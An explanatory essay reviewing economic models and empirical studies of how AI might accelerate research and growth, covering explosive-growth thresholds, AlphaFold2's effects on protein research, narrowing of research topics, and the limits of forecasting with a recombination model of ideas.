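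Automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. Automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. These thresholds assume a formula of the first kind. Automating a task in computer hardware research counts about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating a task in producing final goods, because hardware research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns. Just above the threshold for an explosion, growth could take many decades to become dramatic. But in one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to infinite output within six years.

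Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula of the second kind and get much slower acceleration. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until about 2060. They based the model on past automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary.

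The two sides are closer than these dates suggest. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once AI has taken over the last weak links. The main question is therefore how quickly AI will take over the tasks it cannot yet do.

History suggests that any speed-up from AI will be slow to arrive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article in which Charles Jones says that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Growth did not speed up even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. One reason, according to Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that computers can invert a matrix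 very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

This is good evidence that speeding up one kind of task does little for growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that also chooses what to try, because earlier machines left that choice to people. No one has yet measured the feedback well. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgements, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as something economists need to estimate.

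### Choosing which combinations to test

AI may also raise $P$ by helping inventors choose which combinations to try. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search through possible combinations, not as a replacement for them. In their earlier models, AI ranks candidates such as molecules so scientists can test the most promising first.

For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate molecules work and a laboratory can afford to test 50. If it picks them at random, $P$ is 0.01. If AI ranks the candidates well enough to put five of the working ones in the top 50, $P$ rises to 0.10. Only five of the remaining 950 work, so a random pick from them is about half as likely to succeed as one from the original list. The ranking helps the laboratory find working molecules sooner but doesn't add any to the list. The gain can last only if new candidates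 keep arriving, as they do in Weitzman's model, where inventors have more combinations than they can afford to test.

Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where anomalies are rare, and more with designing things than with finding new questions. They think human judgement is essential for some tasks, particularly where data are sparse. Data on a newly discovered natural effect are likely to be sparse, so AI may do least to increase the supply of basic ideas, which matters most once a pool reaches its ceiling.

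### Near and distant ideas

In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students rarely noticed a useful analogy without a hint. An AI system that has learned from many fields could supply the hint, but scientists and firms might not use the system to combine distant ideas.

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Joshua Gans, 2025) models AI that fills gaps between known results. In this model, scientists ignore weak AI, choose less ambitious projects that suit moderately capable AI, and move to more novel research only when AI is very capable. In a related model, *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) finds that the most able human researchers at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

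Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find the opposite order: AI can favour distant combinations first and nearer ones later. In their model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more knowledge. In the main example, the rate of success at distance $d$ is proportional to

$$e^{-d/(1+2\alpha)},$$

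where $\alpha$ is the share of research tasks that AI performs. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to nearly 1, successes become about twice as frequent at distance 1 but seven times as frequent at distance 3. This encourages firms to try more distant combinations.

Competition has the opposite effect. A firm profits from an innovation only until a rival replaces it with a better one, and a distant combination gives rivals more opportunities to do so. AI also speeds up those rivals. Beyond some level of automation, firms therefore choose nearer combinations, which give rivals less to build on. In the main example, distance peaks when AI performs about 80 per cent of research tasks. In another example, where distant innovations are more valuable and attract more rivals, it peaks at 25 per cent. Knowledge growth there keeps rising until about 70 per cent, because more frequent innovations make up for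 smaller ones, and then slows.

These percentages depend on parameters that Bazzichi and colleagues chose for illustration. If distant combinations gave rivals no extra opportunities, more automation would never lead firms to choose nearer ones. The results do not directly contradict Gans's, because he varies how capable AI is, while Bazzichi and colleagues vary how many tasks it performs. More capable AI could lead a university scientist towards distant ideas while competition pushes companies towards near ones.

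Neither effect can appear in Basnet and Magee's model, because it ignores distance. Ideas also never leave its pool. By contrast, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI advice, if accurate enough, can make people put so little effort into learning that general knowledge eventually vanishes.

### More papers on fewer topics

The largest body of evidence on how AI affects the range of research comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, in which Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.85 times as many citations.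 But AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63 per cent and engagement between scientists by 22 per cent.

Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, so the threefold difference does not mean that AI tripled anyone's output. Papers also differ from attempts in the model because failed attempts often go unpublished. Physics World reports that the papers cover six natural sciences and date from 1980 to 2025, so most predate today's language models.

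The loss of topics is small, but it could matter for recombination. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, fully connected groups missed the best remedies because everyone followed the same path. Scientists who use the same AI tools might converge in a similar way without seeing one another's work. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, suggests that the effect could later reverse, because standardised language makes it easier to carry ideas between fields. He offers this as a prediction to test and expects a recovery only if people select and rework what AI produces.

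### What AlphaFold2 changed

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, allows a cleaner comparison. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins whose shapes were already known with proteins whose first known shape was an AlphaFold2 prediction. Only 8 per cent of the proteins in their data already had a known shape. Basic research on the others rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins with known shapes. Early drug research on them did not rise in the first three years, although that estimate is imprecise. The number of shapes that researchers found by experiment also stayed about the same,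 because they often used the predictions as starting points for experiments.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) is less encouraging about whether AI helps researchers explore new territory. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence. For proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, laboratories deposited 41 per cent more experimental structures in a public archive, and follow-up work on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 per cent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not become more common, and they tended to be closer to known structures. Structures with entirely new folds became rarer. A third analysis, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026), instead presents AlphaFold2 as evidence that AI can expand the frontier of research.

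These findings conflict less than they appear to. Hill and Stein counted papers about a protein, including those that study its function without determining its shape by experiment, while Mohnen and Gans counted only shapes determined by experiment. A good prediction may encourage research on a protein's function and make a first experiment to determine its shape less necessary. The total number of experiments can also stay flat while laboratories move from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones.

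In Basnet and Magee's terms, AlphaFold2 is an instrument that adds to scientific understanding. Under their model, it should eventually lead to more basic ideas, but the model leaves out the steps between knowing a protein's shape and developing a drug. The model also leaves out a problem that Mohnen and Gans point out. Later AI systems are trained on experimental structures, so if laboratories study fewer unfamiliar proteins now, those systems will have less to learn from.

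### Research ideas from language models

Language models can generate many attempts, but the attempts may not be independent. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried to reduce the repetition that earlier studies had found in ideas generated by language models. They gave a language model each of 144 papers on language processing, along with the paper's references and ten methods of scientific discovery. A team of simulated researchers, based on the backgrounds of each paper's real authors, then searched for more literature and criticised and revised the ideas.

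The resulting ideas were more varied and novel than those from earlier methods. Their quality fell between that of rejected and accepted papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. This supports the view that bringing in different kinds of knowledge helps language models recombine ideas. But the comparison covered only the ideas as written, so it does not show how many would work in practice. Language processing is also an easy case for systems trained mostly on text, and the simulated teams drew on people who already worked on the topic.

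Repetition can greatly reduce the value of extra attempts. Suppose a language model draws at random from 200 ideas. The first 200 attempts yield about 126 different ones, and 2,000 attempts yield all 200. Ten times the attempts therefore produce only 58 per cent more ideas. To get the sevenfold rise in $K$, AI systems would have to keep trying new combinations.

### Mathematics, where testing is cheap

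In mathematics, testing can cost very little because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, with no need for a laboratory, patients or a factory. An AI system can therefore try many arguments and quickly discard the ones that fail.

Even so, a count of solved problems would not measure $P$. If an AI system solved 100 of 1,000 open problems, it might have tried many combinations of methods on each one, so the share of combinations that succeeded could be far below 10 per cent. The count also would not show how much of the success came from recombination, because it would not distinguish proofs that combine known methods from proofs that introduce a new one.

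The model's ceiling also fits mathematics poorly. Basnet and Magee let each derived idea use a basic idea only once, but a proof can use the same basic result many times, so mathematicians can derive an unlimited number of theorems from a fixed set of axioms. They do not need a new natural effect to make progress, although they may still run out of interesting results within reach of known methods.

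Success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, mainly because mathematical ideas are unusually easy to test. It is most likely to carry over where computers can run the tests, as in much of software. In drug research, an AI system could propose candidates just as quickly but still have to wait years for clinical trial results.

### How fast AI itself improves

Each domain in Basnet and Magee's model improves at a constant rate, and the fastest domain they had measured improved by 65 per cent a year. AI has improved faster than that. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a system to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, which is a threefold improvement each year, or a continuous rate of 110 per cent.

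The model can produce this rate only under extreme assumptions. More than 60 per cent of attempts would have to succeed, assuming one step per year, $N/2$ attempts, no interactions between components and a scaling factor of 4, the highest that Basnet and Magee suggest. Even if every attempt succeeded, performance could grow only about fivefold a year.

A change in AI's rate of improvement would challenge the model more directly than a high rate would. Suppose AI began to improve seven times as fast. If the cause were a rise in $K$, every domain would speed up by the same factor, and a technology that had improved by 3 per cent a year would improve by about 20 per cent. If batteries and milling machines kept their old pace, the cause would have to lie within AI. Researchers there might be making more attempts, or have found designs in which one change disturbs fewer other parts. Basnet and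 Magee allow for neither, because they treat effort as common to all domains and the interactions between parts as fixed within each domain.

### What forecasters can infer

The model is most useful for working out how a given change in research would affect progress. If AI raises the number of attempts in all fields, progress should speed up in all of them by the same proportion. If AI speeds up only AI research, there is no reason to expect the same acceleration in medicine or energy. If AI mainly finds good combinations sooner, progress may be rapid at first and then slow as those combinations run out.

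The model cannot be used to predict dates, because nobody has measured $P$, the length of a step or the number of basic ideas. A few years of rapid growth cannot replace those measurements. With ten times the attempts, a pool of ten ideas grows about a hundredfold in six steps and then stops growing. A forecaster who had data on only the first four steps would see almost exactly exponential growth and no sign that it would stop.

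A forecaster also cannot use the model to rule out an explosion, because it assumes that attempts rise only in proportion to the pool. AI could break this assumption if better ideas make AI systems cheaper to run, so that each new idea leads to more attempts than the last. Suppose attempts rise in proportion to $N^{1.1}$ instead of $N$, and the pool starts out growing at the usual rate of 0.118. Without a ceiling, the pool would become infinite after about 85 steps. Yet when it had grown tenfold, its percentage growth rate would be only 26 per cent higher than at the start, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide that change.
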